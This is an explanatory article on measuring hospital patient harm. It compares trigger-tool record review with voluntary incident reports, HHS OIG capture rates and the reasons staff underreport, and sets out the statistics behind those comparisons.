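Griffin and Resar focused on harm partly because they thought clinicians and managers would take an injured patient more seriously than a breach of procedure. They also wanted to shift attention from individual blame to the way the hospital works. The drawback is that the count leaves out near misses and doesn't explain the harm it includes. In the example, the hospital learns that morphine oversedated a patient, but it would need a separate investigation to find out whether the second dose was a mistake.

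Reviewers don't judge preventability either, so a manager can't tell from the rate how much of the harm the hospital could have avoided. Researchers often add this judgment afterward. Sharek cites three US studies that used the tool, in which reviewers judged 44% to 63% of adverse events preventable.

Resar says the tool leaves out omissions because a single record rarely contains evidence of them and because the findings sound accusatory. In practice, harmful treatment and missing treatment are hard to separate. Reviewers count pressure ulcers that develop in hospital and falls there that injure the patient, even though these often happen because staff failed to do something, such as turn a patient in bed.

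The exclusion mainly affects missed diagnoses and untreated disease. For example, a cardiac arrest is a trigger, but under Griffin and Resar's rules it isn't an adverse event if it happened because nobody noticed that the patient's pneumonia was getting worse.

### How often the tool is right

In November 2025, Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues published a review of 100 studies from 37 countries that used the Global Trigger Tool, the Harvard criteria or a related list. For the Global Trigger Tool, they report an average sensitivity of 86.6% and an average positive predictive value of 54.5%, so slightly more than half of the flagged records contained an adverse event. The averages for the Harvard criteria were 84.5% and 43.9%.

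These averages rest on little evidence. Two thirds of the studies reported no predictive value, and only 10 of the 75 that used the Global Trigger Tool reported values for the tool as a whole. The averages are also unweighted, so a study of a hundred records counts as much as a study of several thousand. An earlier review of eight studies put the tool's positive predictive value at only 30.4%.

The reported averages are also not quite consistent with each other. The average specificity was 68.2%. If 30% of patients suffered harm, that specificity and the average sensitivity would imply a positive predictive value of 54%, close to the reported figure. They would also imply that about 92% of unflagged records were free of harm, but the reported average is 80.9%. This is probably because different studies contributed to different averages.

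The share of patients harmed also varied, from 7.2% to 35.1% in studies that used the original tool. With the same sensitivity and specificity, the tool would have a positive predictive value of only 23% in a hospital where 10% of patients were harmed.

Gutiérrez-Mendoza and colleagues conclude that the tool has "relatively strong predictive values". Sharek provides some support for the sensitivity figure, putting it at 90% in the 2011 three-hospital study, though neither figure accounts for harm that nobody recorded.

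The modest positive predictive value is less of a problem, because a false alarm adds only a few minutes of reading for the reviewer. Resar considers the accuracy of individual triggers less important than whether reviewers can find a trigger easily and quickly judge whether it led to harm.

### Versions for other patients and settings

A hospital interested only in drug-related harm can use the Medication module alone, according to IHI's *Introduction to Trigger Tools for Identifying Adverse Events*, or the older drug-event tool on which IHI based it. IHI also had separate tools for surgery and childbirth before it built them into the Global Trigger Tool. The Global Trigger Tool excludes patients under 18, but Sharek and other researchers have developed versions for newborns in intensive care and for drug-related harm in children's hospitals. Other versions cover mental health, cancer and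 emergency care.

Primary care has received less attention. In *Development and validation of trigger tools in primary care*, Dhamanti, Zairina and colleagues (2025) found only five relevant studies published between 2016 and 2023, even after including some that also covered hospitals. One of the five tested a score for predicting which older emergency patients would be admitted, return or die, which is a different task from detecting harm.

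Van Melle and colleagues looked for safety incidents among Dutch patients moving between their family doctor and the hospital. They tested the method on 194 incidents that they could identify objectively, such as a late letter to the family doctor. Their reviewers found only 43. The reviewers agreed with each other slightly less often than expected by chance (kappa −0.15).

Narrower searches did better. Knoll and colleagues searched for US patients whose blood tests showed very poorly controlled diabetes and who had not had a timely repeat test. Of the patients they flagged, 89% had in fact missed the test. Murphy and colleagues searched for delayed follow-up of possible signs of cancer, with positive predictive values of 56% for colorectal cancer and 82% for liver cancer. Both teams were looking for omissions, which the Global Trigger Tool mostly leaves out. They could find them because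 they had specified what follow-up each patient should have had, and the record usually showed whether it happened.

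## How many more events does record review find than voluntary reports?

Record review usually finds far more adverse events than voluntary reports do, but the published ratios range between about 1 and 89. The best-known figure, ten times as many, comes from a comparison with billing codes, not with reports. The ratio depends heavily on what a study counts as harm and what it accepts as a report.

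### Where "ten times" comes from

Classen and colleagues compared three methods on the same patients, a random sample of 795 adults admitted to three large US teaching hospitals in October 2004 who stayed more than 24 hours. One team of four reviewers and two physicians applied the Global Trigger Tool to every record. The other two methods were the Patient Safety Indicators and each hospital's voluntary reporting system. All three hospitals had well-established safety programs, so there is no obvious reason to think their staff reported less than staff at most hospitals.

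| Hospital | Global Trigger Tool | Patient Safety Indicators | Voluntary reports |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 161 | 13 | 0 |
| B | 92 | 13 | 3 |
| C | 101 | 9 | 1 |
| Total | 354 | 35 | 4 |

The "ten times" figure compares the 354 events found with the trigger tool to the 35 found from billing codes. Voluntary reports captured only 4 events, so the ratio for them is about 89. The two ratios are easy to confuse because Classen and colleagues group voluntary reports with the billing-code indicators in their abstract and write that these methods missed 90% of the adverse events.

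Their title adds to the confusion by saying that adverse events may be ten times greater "than previously measured", which could also mean a comparison with older studies. That comparison happens to give a similar ratio, since Classen and colleagues found harm in 33.2% of admissions, about nine times the 3.7% in the Harvard study. But they attribute part of that gap to their broader definition of harm.

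The ratio of 89 is very imprecise because it is based on only four reports. A 95% confidence interval for a count of four runs from about 1 to 10, which puts the ratio between about 35 and 325. The ratio was 31 at hospital B and 101 at hospital C. Hospital A has no ratio because its staff reported none of the 161 events.

The ratio also changes with the severity of the harm. More than half of the trigger tool's events (204) were category E, temporary harm that did not lengthen the stay, and staff reported none. Without category E, the ratio falls to 150 to 4, or about 38. If we count only permanent harm, harm that needed life-saving treatment, and death, it is 26 to 2, or 13. Two reports are too few to show that staff are better at reporting severe harm, and Classen and colleagues did not think staff were. But the calculation shows how much a broad definition of harm can raise the ratio.

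### Did the methods find the same events?

Classen and colleagues give a total of 393 adverse events for "all three methods combined". This is the sum of the three methods' separate counts (354 + 35 + 4), and the counts also add up this way at every level of severity. Either no two methods found the same event, or the total counts some events more than once. The main article gives no rule for handling overlaps.

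Some events were probably counted twice, because trigger tool reviewers start with a patient's discharge codes, and the Patient Safety Indicators are searches of those same codes. The deaths also suggest double counting. About a third of the sample had an adverse event, and according to the article 2.36% of those patients died, which is about six people. Yet the total includes eight adverse events graded as deaths, four from the trigger tool and four from the indicators. Two separate injuries can contribute to one death, but a simpler explanation is that both methods found some of the same deaths.

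This doesn't affect the ratios of 10 and 89, which use each method's own count, but it does affect the claim that the trigger tool found 90% of all the events. That percentage is 354 divided by 393, and 393 is the correct total only if no two methods found the same event. Classen and colleagues describe 393 as a combined total, and they arranged a more thorough expert review at only one of the three hospitals. An essay on AHRQ PSNet instead describes the 393 as events that expert chart review had found, which would make 90% a measure of the tool's sensitivity.

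Their published rates also seem to use different totals. The rate of 49 events per 100 admissions matches 393 events, while the rate of 91 per 1,000 patient-days fits 354 much better. With 354 events, the first rate would be 45 per 100 admissions.

### The detailed check at hospital A

At hospital A, a separate physician-led team reviewed everything available on the sampled patients, including their health history outside the sampled stay and their financial and administrative records. Classen and colleagues used this team's findings as a stand-in for the truth. They also tested the Utah/Missouri Adverse Event Classification, which searches billing data for many more codes than the Patient Safety Indicators do.

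| Method | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| Global Trigger Tool | 94.9% | 100% |
| Utah/Missouri classification | 46.6% | 90.1% |
| Patient Safety Indicators | 5.8% | 98.5% |
| Voluntary reports | 0% | 100% |

These figures count patients with at least one adverse event, not individual events. The journal first printed 8.5% for the sensitivity of the Patient Safety Indicators and later corrected it. The perfect specificity of voluntary reporting is meaningless, because a system that records no events can't produce false alarms.

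The trigger tool identified about 16 times as many harmed patients as the Patient Safety Indicators, but only about twice as many as the Utah/Missouri classification. The "ten times" figure is therefore due more to the short list of harms in the Patient Safety Indicators than to billing codes in general. The Utah/Missouri classification covers a longer list, but it wrongly flagged about one in ten unharmed patients.

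In the table, the sensitivities of the trigger tool and the Patient Safety Indicators add up to more than 100%, so both methods must have flagged at least one of the same harmed patients, though possibly for different injuries.

All ten authors, including Griffin and Resar, had ties to IHI, which developed the trigger tool and paid for part of the study. Classen also worked for a technology company, and another author worked for a patient safety firm. These ties make it more important to see what people with less of a stake in the tool have found, though they don't make the counts wrong.

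### Tracing each injury back to the hospital

The Office of Inspector General at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) checks how well federal health programs work, including Medicare, which mainly insures people aged 65 and over. For its report *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* (2012), investigators asked the hospitals whether they had a record of injuries that reviewers had already found.

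The injuries came from a national sample of 780 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2008. Nurses screened their records with a modified version of the Global Trigger Tool, and the investigators also looked for certain billing codes and for readmissions within 30 days. Physicians then reviewed 420 cases and identified 302 harm events. HHS OIG sent each hospital a description of the event and asked whether an incident reporting system had captured it. Hospitals that answered yes had to supply documents.

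Hospitals gave answers about 293 of the events and had captured 40 of them, a national capture rate of 13.7% (confidence interval 10.0% to 18.4%). The reviewers therefore found about seven events for every one the hospitals had captured. Eleven of the 40 were only in specialized systems, such as infection-tracking logs. If we count only the 29 in general incident reporting systems, the ratio is ten to one, which happens to match Classen and colleagues' figure from billing codes.

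Hospitals were no better at capturing serious harm. They had reports of only 2 of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death. The type of event mattered much more:

| Type of event | Found by reviewers | Captured by hospitals |
|---|---|---|
| Fall with injury | 5 | 5 |
| Less severe pressure ulcer | 19 | 5 |
| Delirium or other mental change from medication | 29 | 7 |
| Low blood sugar from medication | 17 | 2 |
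| Too much intravenous fluid | 24 | 0 |

A hospital where most of the harmful events are falls could have a ratio close to 1, while one with many cases of fluid overload could have a very high ratio, even if staff at both were equally willing to report.

HHS OIG probably got a much lower ratio than Classen and colleagues (7 versus 89) partly because it accepted entries in specialized logs and told hospital staff exactly which patient and event to look for. The definition of harm can't explain the difference, because both counted temporary harm that needed treatment. Chance can't easily explain it either, since even if Classen and colleagues had found ten reports instead of four, that would have been less than 3% of the trigger tool's events. The true capture rate in the HHS OIG study may have been higher than 13.7%, because hospitals were searching for reports from two years earlier, and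 some may not have kept them or wanted to disclose them.

### Did hospitals capture 51% of harm in 2018?

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with 770 Medicare patients who left hospital in October 2018. Reviewers had found 299 harm events, and in 2023 the hospitals answered questions about 266 of them. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* gives the exact share as 49%, which does not mean that hospitals captured the other 51%.

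Hospitals had definitely captured only 94 of the 266 events, or 35%. Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems* reports that HHS OIG could not tell whether hospitals had captured another 16%.

| Status of the event | Share | Number in the sample |
|---|---|---|
| Captured | 35% | 94 |
| Unclear | 16% | About 42 |
| Not captured | 49% | About 130 |

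The 51% therefore includes both the events that hospitals captured and the unclear ones. It would be the capture rate only if hospitals had captured every unclear event. Excluding the unclear events, the rate is 94 out of about 224, or 42%. The national percentages and the sample counts agree once the unclear events are listed separately.

HHS OIG's companion memo, *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025), compares the 49% with the 86% that hospitals missed in 2008 and suggests that hospitals have improved. They may have, but the two figures measure different things, because the earlier study covered incident reporting systems while the later one covered "incident reporting or other surveillance systems". According to TechTarget, the other surveillance systems include automated bedside alerts that warn staff about a patient, for example in sepsis monitoring.

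According to Fierce Healthcare, hospitals most often detected the 94 events through record review (54%) and real-time monitoring (40%). So they found about half of the events counted as captured in 2018 by reading patients' records, the method that the 2008 study had compared with incident reports. We therefore can't tell from the 35% whether staff had become more willing to report. Voluntary reports alone captured at most 42% of the events with a clear answer.

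Far fewer events reach anyone outside the hospital. Federal or state rules required hospitals to report 15 of the 94 captured events, but HHS OIG found that they had reported only five. They had voluntarily reported seven others to outside bodies, for a total of 12 of the original 266 events. This total excludes reports to patient safety organizations, which federal law keeps confidential. In the 2008 sample, hospitals had reported only three of 293 events to state systems, although state rules covered 35 of them. Reviewers therefore found about 98 events for every one reported to those systems.

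### Other comparisons with routine reports

In several comparisons within individual hospitals, record review found between 7 and 89 times as many events as voluntary reporting. *The incident reporting system does not detect adverse drug events* (Cullen, Bates and Small, 1995) reported that only 6% of the drug-related injuries had a matching incident report, a ratio of about 17. Over eight months on nine medical and surgical units, manual review found 398 adverse drug events and voluntary reporting found 23, also a ratio of about 17. In a British comparison, case note review found 110 admissions in which a safety incident had harmed the patient, and the routine reporting system had recorded six of them, a ratio of 18.

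These three results are surprisingly close, given that two cover only drug injuries and the other counts admissions instead of events. They fit the range in *Trigger Tool–Based Automated Adverse Event Detection in Electronic Health Records*, a systematic review that puts the yield of voluntary reporting at 2% to 8%, which corresponds to ratios between about 12 and 50.

Griffin and Resar give a more optimistic figure in the trigger tool manual, where they write that staff report 10% to 20% of errors. This is a share of all errors, including harmless ones, so it doesn't show that there are 5 to 10 times as many injuries as staff report. They add that 90% to 95% of the reported errors do no harm. Out of 1,000 errors, staff would report 100 to 200, and only 5 to 20 of those reports would involve an injury. We can't calculate the share of injuries that staff report without knowing how many of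 the unreported errors injured someone.

### When doctors reported as many events as reviewers found

One comparison had a completely different result. *Physician reporting compared with medical-record review to identify adverse medical events* (1993) covered all 3,146 admissions to the medical service of a US teaching hospital between November 1990 and March 1991. The researchers used the hospital's e-mail system to collect reports from doctors in training. A. C. O'Neil was the lead author, and Brennan, of the Harvard study, was a co-author.

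The doctors reported 89 adverse events and a two-stage record review found 85, but only 41 patients appeared in both sets of results. If we treat each patient as having one event, the doctors found 48 events that the reviewers missed, and the reviewers found 44 that the doctors missed. O'Neil and colleagues report a kappa of 0.52, although these counts give about 0.46.

Reporting also cost much less, at about $15,000 (roughly $170 per event) compared with $54,000 (roughly $640 per event) for the record review. The doctors were more likely to report preventable harm, and O'Neil and colleagues give the preventable share as 62.5% for reports and 32% for record review. These percentages probably cover only the events that one method found and the other missed, since 62.5% is exactly 30 of 48, and no whole number of events out of 89 gives that percentage.

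The study shows that doctors can report far more harm than they usually do when a hospital makes a serious effort to ask them. The computer system at LDS Hospital also accepted staff reports, which covered about one in eight of its drug-related injuries.

However, the reviewers in O'Neil's study found only 85 events, or 2.7 per 100 admissions, far fewer than users of the Global Trigger Tool typically find. At the rate in Classen and colleagues' sample, 45 per 100 admissions, they would have found about 1,400 events, 16 times as many as the doctors reported. The hospitals and patients were different, and the doctors would presumably also have reported more under a broader definition. But they would be unlikely to file 1,400 reports in four months, so the two counts were probably equal partly because the study used a narrow definition of what to count.

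### Estimating what both methods missed

Because O'Neil and colleagues published the overlap, we can use a technique called capture-recapture to estimate how many events neither method found. Biologists use it to count animals, such as the fish in a lake. They catch some fish, mark them and put them back. If half of the fish in a second catch have marks, the first catch probably contained about half of the fish in the lake.

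Here the doctors' reports are the first catch and the record review is the second. The doctors had reported 41 of the 85 events that reviewers found, or 48%. If they reported 48% of all events, then their 89 reports imply a total of about 185. The general formula is:

total = (a × b) / overlap = (89 × 85) / 41 ≈ 185

The two methods together found 89 + 85 − 41 = 133 events, so both would have missed about 52 of the estimated 185. Because these numbers are small, chance alone gives the estimated total a 95% confidence interval of roughly 155 to 212.

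The formula assumes that the two methods are independent, meaning that reviewers are equally likely to find an event whether or not a doctor reported it. That is doubtful in a hospital. A major bleed is easy for a doctor to notice and leaves many traces in the record, while doctors and reviewers may both miss a mild drug reaction. A doctor who reports an event may also write a fuller note about it, which would help reviewers find it.

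For example, suppose there are 100 obvious events and 100 subtle ones, and each method finds 80% of the obvious events and 10% of the subtle ones. Each method then finds 90 events. If the methods work independently within each group, 64 obvious events and one subtle event are found by both, or 65 in total. The formula gives (90 × 90) / 65, or about 125 events, but there are 200.

The estimate can also be too high. This happens if doctors tend to report mistakes that never appear in the record, while reviewers find complications that doctors consider too routine to report, because fewer events are then found by both methods. The difference in preventability suggests that this happened to some extent. The estimate of 185 could therefore be too low or too high, and it covers only the kinds of harm that O'Neil and colleagues were looking for.

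The larger studies don't provide the numbers the formula needs. Taken literally, Classen and colleagues' combined total means that no two methods found the same event, so the formula would divide by zero. HHS OIG asked hospitals only about events its own reviewers had found, so nobody knows how many other injuries the hospitals had on file for the same patients.

### Why no single multiplier holds

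That gap in HHS OIG's data also affects how to read its capture rates. A capture rate of 14% means that reviewers found seven times as many events as hospitals did only if the hospitals recorded no events that the reviewers missed. In O'Neil's study, the doctors captured 41 of the reviewers' 85 events, or 48%. Record review found slightly fewer events in total than reporting did, although the 48% rate alone would imply that it found twice as many.

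So a hospital can't estimate its total harm by multiplying its incident reports by ten, or by any other number from the table below. It would need to review a sample of its own records and compare the events it finds with its incident reports. The ratios for Cullen and HHS OIG come from capture rates, so they leave out events that only the hospitals knew about.

| Source | What counted | Compared with | Result | Ratio |
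|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classen and colleagues | All physical harm that needed intervention | Voluntary reports | 354 to 4 | 89 |
| Classen and colleagues | The same, without category E | Voluntary reports | 150 to 4 | 38 |
| Classen and colleagues | All physical harm that needed intervention | Patient Safety Indicators | 354 to 35 | 10 |
| British case note review | Admissions with a harmful incident | Routine incident reports | 110 to 6 | 18 |
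| Cullen and colleagues | Drug-related injuries | Incident reports | 6% captured | 17 |
| Review of nine hospital units | Drug-related injuries | Voluntary reports | 398 to 23 | 17 |
| HHS OIG, 2008 patients | Temporary and more serious harm | General incident reporting systems | 29 of 293 captured | 10 |
| HHS OIG, 2008 patients | Temporary and more serious harm | General and specialized reporting systems | 40 of 293 captured | 7 |
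| HHS OIG, 2018 patients | Temporary and more serious harm | Reporting and any other surveillance | 94 of 266 captured, about 42 unclear | 2 to 3 |
| O'Neil and colleagues | Adverse events on a medical service | Doctors' reports by e-mail | 85 to 89 | 1 |

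## Why do staff not report most harm, and what are reports good for?

An injury is reported only if someone notices it, sees it as harm, believes the hospital wants to hear about it, finds time to fill in a form, and feels safe admitting what happened. Even if each step loses only a minority of injuries, most can go unreported. The table shows this for 100 injuries, using invented percentages.

| Step | Share that get through | Injuries left |
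|---|---|---|
| Someone notices the injury | 70% | 70 |
| They see it as harm | 60% | 42 |
| They think the hospital wants a report | 60% | 25 |
| They find the time | 70% | 18 |
| They feel safe reporting it | 80% | 14 |

The result matches the 14% capture rate that HHS OIG found for 2008 patients, although other percentages could produce it too. If staff lost all fear of reporting, this hospital would get 18 reports instead of 14, so even a completely successful campaign against blame could leave most harm unreported. Improving every step by ten percentage points would bring the number of reports to 28.

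### Harm that staff consider normal

For its 2012 report, HHS OIG asked hospitals why each missing injury was not in their incident reporting systems. The percentages below are shares of all 293 events and add up to slightly more than 100 because of rounding.

| Explanation | Share of all events |
|---|---|
| Staff saw no error | 12% |
| The injury was an expected outcome or side effect | 12% |
| It did little harm, or staff put it right | 11% |
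| It was not on the hospital's mandatory reporting list | 9% |
| It happens often in hospitals | 8% |
| Symptoms appeared after the patient went home | 5% |
| The patient had a history of similar events | 4% |
| No reason given | 2% |
| Staff usually report this kind of event, but did not this time | 25% |
| The hospital captured the event | 14% |

Administrators thought staff had not considered about 62% of the events reportable. Even if staff had reported everything they usually report, the capture rate would have risen only to 38%. Some of the unreported events were very common problems. For example, staff reported only one of 17 catheter-related injuries, such as infections.

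These explanations are administrators' guesses, about two years later, at what their colleagues had been thinking, but the hospitals' instructions make them plausible. Administrators at 34 hospitals told HHS OIG that they wanted staff to report any harm, yet none of those hospitals had a list of events that staff must report. Many staff seem to have thought incident reports were for errors, while the reviewers were counting injuries.

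The 2025 report found much the same problem. According to TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported*, staff did not consider 46% of the missed events to be harm and could not distinguish another 20% from the patient's underlying disease. For 16% (18% according to Fierce Healthcare), recording that kind of event was not standard practice. Hospitals thought their systems should have captured only 8% of the missed events.

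These are percentages of missed events, so they are not directly comparable with the 62%, which would be about 72% on the same basis. Events of a kind that staff usually report would make up 29%. The two studies' categories don't match exactly, but in both, staff's narrow ideas of harm explain many more of the missed events than simple lapses do.

Some people think a narrow idea of harm is right. RACmonitor's *Are 25 Percent of Hospital Patients Really Harmed?* objects to HHS OIG's use of the word "harm" because it implies that somebody is at fault. Its example is a stroke patient who couldn't swallow and needed a feeding tube. The decision to use a tube was entirely proper, but the patient inhaled some of the feed and developed pneumonia. RACmonitor thinks the vast majority of the events that HHS OIG called harm were well-known side effects like this one.

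The objection is fair about blame, but a known side effect can still be preventable. According to HHS OIG's companion memo, its reviewers judged that better care could have prevented 43% of the harm events in the 2018 sample. A hospital that never records pneumonia after tube feeding also can't find out whether its patients get it more often than they should. HHS OIG's *Adverse Events Toolkit* suggests that staff often fail to acknowledge harm because it is so routine.

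In 2012 HHS OIG recommended a national list of potentially reportable events to educate staff. In 2025 it was still asking federal agencies to agree on common definitions of harm. AHRQ and the agency that runs Medicare (CMS) both accepted the 2025 recommendation, but HHS OIG lists it as open, with updates due in October 2026 and February 2027.

### Workload, fear and the gap between doctors and nurses

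Nurses filed 31 of the 40 reports in HHS OIG's 2012 study. One reason may be that many doctors don't know how to file one. In early 2007, Kreckler, Catchpole and colleagues surveyed 55 doctors and 82 nurses in the surgical department of a British teaching hospital (*Factors influencing incident reporting in surgical care*). Among those who knew that the reporting system existed, 98% of the nurses but only 43% of the doctors could find a form. Most of the doctors (69%) had not filed a report in the previous year.

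The doctors also had their own idea of what belonged in a report. Only 15% said they would usually report a pressure sore, while 53% would usually report a mistake with a blood-group test if it harmed the patient. Kreckler and colleagues doubt that surgeons were hiding their complications, because surgeons discuss these openly at regular meetings about deaths and complications. The hospital may therefore have known about many of these injuries even though they were not in its reporting system.

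Staff also weigh whether a report is worth the effort. In an Australian survey cited by *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, more than half of the doctors and over 40% of the nurses thought the form took too long or the incident was too trivial. Administrators told HHS OIG that staff may assume a colleague will file the report. Understaffing probably makes underreporting worse. In a 2024 survey of 284,036 people at 445 US hospitals, only 55% said their workplace had enough staff for the workload, according to AONL's *AHRQ hospital safety culture report shows high teamwork scores*.

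The evidence on whether fear keeps staff from reporting is mixed. Kreckler and colleagues found that fear mattered less than the other barriers they asked about, such as lack of time and feedback. But in *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, a survey of 211 people, 59% were worried about legal action and 49% about discipline, while only 34% said the form took too long. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, 26 of 39 surgeons and urologists felt a report was about the person and not the problem.

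These surveys are all small, and what people say about their motives may not match what they do. Fear may also depend on the hospital and on whose mistake it was. But fear can't easily explain the largest group of missing reports, because staff have little reason to fear reporting something they don't regard as harm.

### Why more reports can be good news

A change at any of the five steps affects the number of reports, even if care stays the same. Suppose a hospital injures 200 patients in a year and staff report 14% of the injuries, which gives 28 reports. The next year, better care reduces the injuries to 160, and a simpler form and clearer instructions double the reporting rate to 28%. The hospital now gets about 45 reports, 60% more than the year before, even though harm has fallen by 20%.

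Reports to England's national database have risen far more than worsening care could plausibly explain. Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015), in *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, analyzed 5.9 million reports from general hospitals. The hospitals sent in 66,931 between 2003 and 2005, while the system was new, and about 1.09 million in a single year by 2013.

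Howell and colleagues also tested whether hospitals that reported more were less safe. They found essentially no correlation between reporting rates and death rates adjusted for how ill the patients were (−0.01). Reporting was higher where staff said the hospital encouraged it (0.26) and gave them feedback about changes (0.20), and lower where they said it punished people involved in incidents (−0.18). These correlations are weak, and the strongest accounts for only about 7% of the variation in how hospitals ranked.

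A death rate is a crude measure of safety, so the study doesn't prove that report counts contain no information about safety. But it gives a regulator no basis for treating a hospital with many reports as dangerous, or one with few as safe. Howell and colleagues advise against using reporting rates to judge hospital safety, but England's hospital regulator was already doing so.

A rise in reports may also be a temporary improvement. In AHRQ PSNet's *In Conversation With…Kaveh G. Shojania, MD* (2011), Shojania, a Canadian patient safety researcher, says a 30% increase probably means staff are more engaged. He warns that they will lose interest within a year or two if they never hear back and nothing gets fixed. The count would then fall, and a manager who treated it as a measure of harm would think care had improved.

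### What a report can do that a count can't

The strongest defenders of incident reports want hospitals to investigate them rather than count them. Macrae (2015) argues in *The problem with incident reporting* that hospitals copied the wrong part of aviation's reporting system. Airlines use a report as a prompt to investigate, and they had decades of experience with investigations before they built their reporting systems. Hospitals built the databases without the investigators, and Macrae writes that "we collect too much and do too little".

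For this purpose, reports have several advantages over record review. They can cover near misses, such as the penicillin order that a pharmacist stops in time, where the same error might harm the next patient. About 70% of the English reports described incidents that did no harm, so they are a poor measure of injuries. But Shojania argues that how much a hospital can learn from an incident does not depend on whether it harmed anyone.

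Staff also know things that never reach the record. In the earlier example of the man with the new knee, the record shows two doses of morphine and then naloxone. The nurse who gave the second dose might know that the first had not yet appeared on the screen when she checked. Hospital administrators told HHS OIG that they valued staff reports mainly for this kind of detail about circumstances and possible causes.

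Reports are also much better at finding rare events. Suppose a hospital with 20,000 admissions a year operates on the wrong leg once. If it reviews 240 random records, the chance that the sample includes this patient is 1.2%. But everyone in the operating room may know about the mistake the same day. Shojania sees a benefit in pooling several hospitals' reports of faulty equipment, because if the same infusion pump causes trouble in all of them, they can press the manufacturer to redesign it.

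The last advantage of reports is speed. Trigger tool reviewers wait until a patient has been out of hospital for more than 30 days, by which time staff may have forgotten important details. Shojania would like investigators to start within 48 hours. He suggests a telephone hotline where staff could leave the patient's name and a brief reason for the call. Macrae also favors short reports, because first accounts are often wrong and a proper investigation will supply the details. Shorter forms would also remove one of the reasons staff don't report.

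Macrae proposes sending reports to an independent safety team instead of the reporter's manager, who might filter out bad news or use it to punish someone. *Sick Children Crying for Help*, a commentary on reports about children's care, also raises the concern about punishment. It notes that reports often gave "failure to follow protocol" as a cause, and raises the possibility that some were really a way of disciplining colleagues. It still concludes that hospitals should keep using the reports and analyze them better.

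Macrae and Shojania both think hospitals collect too many reports of common events, especially falls, which made up about a fifth of 1.7 million reports to the English system. Hospitals already know that patients fall and know many of the risk factors, so another detailed account adds little. Shojania would record falls with a short checklist of factors such as sedatives and lighting, which would leave investigators free to examine events that only a report is likely to reveal.

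The volume of reports is a serious problem for this approach. A physician writing on the medical blog KevinMD (2009) estimated that filing, reading and acting on reports took $1.6 million of staff time a year at one hospital. The national estimate was $2.4 billion for 30 million reports, or about $80 each, and the physician thought that most of this work produced no useful insights. By 2011 the interviewer in the Shojania conversation worked at a hospital that received 15,000 reports a year. Shojania doubted that a hospital could take on even 40 major fixes a year, or one for every 375 reports.

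Opinions differ somewhat on whether the other 374 are useful. Shojania thinks that aggregate totals are useless but that managers can look for patterns, for instance in medication errors. *Opportunities for incident reporting* is a reply to Macrae from a group that had analyzed more than 50,000 written reports from primary care. It agrees that simply collecting more reports is the wrong aim but sees more potential in studying existing ones. *Patient safety's missing link* (Hibbert, Healey and colleagues, 2016) likewise argues that very large collections are uniquely suited to revealing risks, and that health systems have concentrated on reporting incidents instead of responding to them. All of these positions depend on somebody having the time and authority to act on a report.

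### What hospitals did with the harm they knew about

HHS OIG's two studies show how often hospitals acted on an injury they had captured. In the 2025 report, OIG had enough information to tell whether the hospital had acted for 48 of the 94 captured events.

| | 2008 patients | 2018 patients |
|---|---|---|
| Captured events with enough information | 40 | 48 |
| Investigated | 28 (70%) | 17 (35%) |
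| Led to a change | 5 (13%) | 11 (23%) |

TechTarget compares the 17 investigations with all 94 captured events, which implies that hospitals investigated 18% of them. That would be correct only if hospitals had investigated none of the other 46 events.

Hospitals investigated a smaller share of the events in the later study, but a larger share led to a change. The numbers are too small to show that hospitals had become better at learning. The studies may also have defined change differently, since the earlier one counted changes to policy or practice and the later one counted improvements that included staff training and closer monitoring. In both studies, at least three quarters of these events led to no change.

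A low rate of investigation may be acceptable, since Macrae and Shojania both want hospitals to choose a few important events and examine them well. The hospitals' reasons for not investigating are more worrying. According to Fierce Healthcare, they thought an event was not preventable, already knew its cause and had dealt with it, or regarded it as a known complication. Staff gave some of the same reasons for not recording harm. Better detection won't help much if managers then dismiss the injuries as normal.

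Most of the 2018 events were found through record review or patient monitoring, so these figures are a better test of follow-up in general than of staff reports. They can't show whether an investigation that starts with a nurse's account is more likely to lead to a useful change than one that starts with a trigger in a record.

Hospitals also disclosed only about a third of the events to patients, according to TechTarget. HHS OIG considers disclosure good practice, partly because patients can contribute their own accounts to an investigation.

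### Reports that hospitals had to make

Hospitals made five of the 15 outside reports required for the 2018 patients. They reported four of the nine infections reportable under federal rules and one of the eight events reportable under state rules. The event reported under state rules was a bleed from a blood thinner that caused permanent brain injury. Two events fell under both sets of rules.

HHS OIG concluded from its study of the 2008 patients that most of the unreported events never reached the states because the hospitals' own systems had not identified them. That can't explain the 2018 figures, which cover only events the hospitals had captured.

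Some harm goes unreported because staff are confused about the rules. One hospital did not report a bowel infection because staff believed the patient had arrived with it, but HHS OIG's physicians found that it had developed more than three days after admission. In other cases, the hospital had lost track of whether it had reported the harm. One patient died after waiting five days for surgery to treat dying intestinal tissue, and staff could not confirm whether anyone had told the state.

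HHS OIG counted "don't know" as not reported, so the true number of reported events may be higher than five. With only 15 events, the 95% confidence interval for the one-third reporting rate is also wide, from about 12% to 62%. But some of the unreported harm was serious, including two deaths and two permanent injuries.

Outside inspections have done little to correct this. For HHS OIG's 2012 report, accrediting bodies said they rarely examined how hospitals detected harm unless another problem came up. In 2025 HHS OIG recommended that CMS have inspectors prioritize the rule that hospitals must track and analyze harm. CMS neither agreed nor disagreed, and HHS OIG's tracker lists the recommendation as closed and unimplemented since November 2025.

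## How far can the results of record review be trusted?

Every capture rate is calculated as if the reviewers' verdicts were correct, but a second team reviewing the same records often disagrees with the first. Record review is fairly dependable for estimating roughly how much harm a large group of patients suffered. It is much less dependable for judging whether better care would have prevented a particular injury, or for showing that a hospital has become safer.

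### Two teams and 318 records

When a second team reviewed 318 of the Harvard records again, kappa was much lower for negligence than for adverse events. The counts that Brennan and colleagues published for those records show why.

| | Adverse event | Negligence |
|---|---|---|
| Yes in both reviews | 35 | 4 |
| Yes in review A only | 13 | 9 |
| Yes in review B only | 21 | 12 |
| No in both reviews | 249 | 293 |
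| Observed agreement | 89% | 93% |
| Agreement expected by chance | 73% | 91% |
| Kappa | 0.61 | 0.24 |

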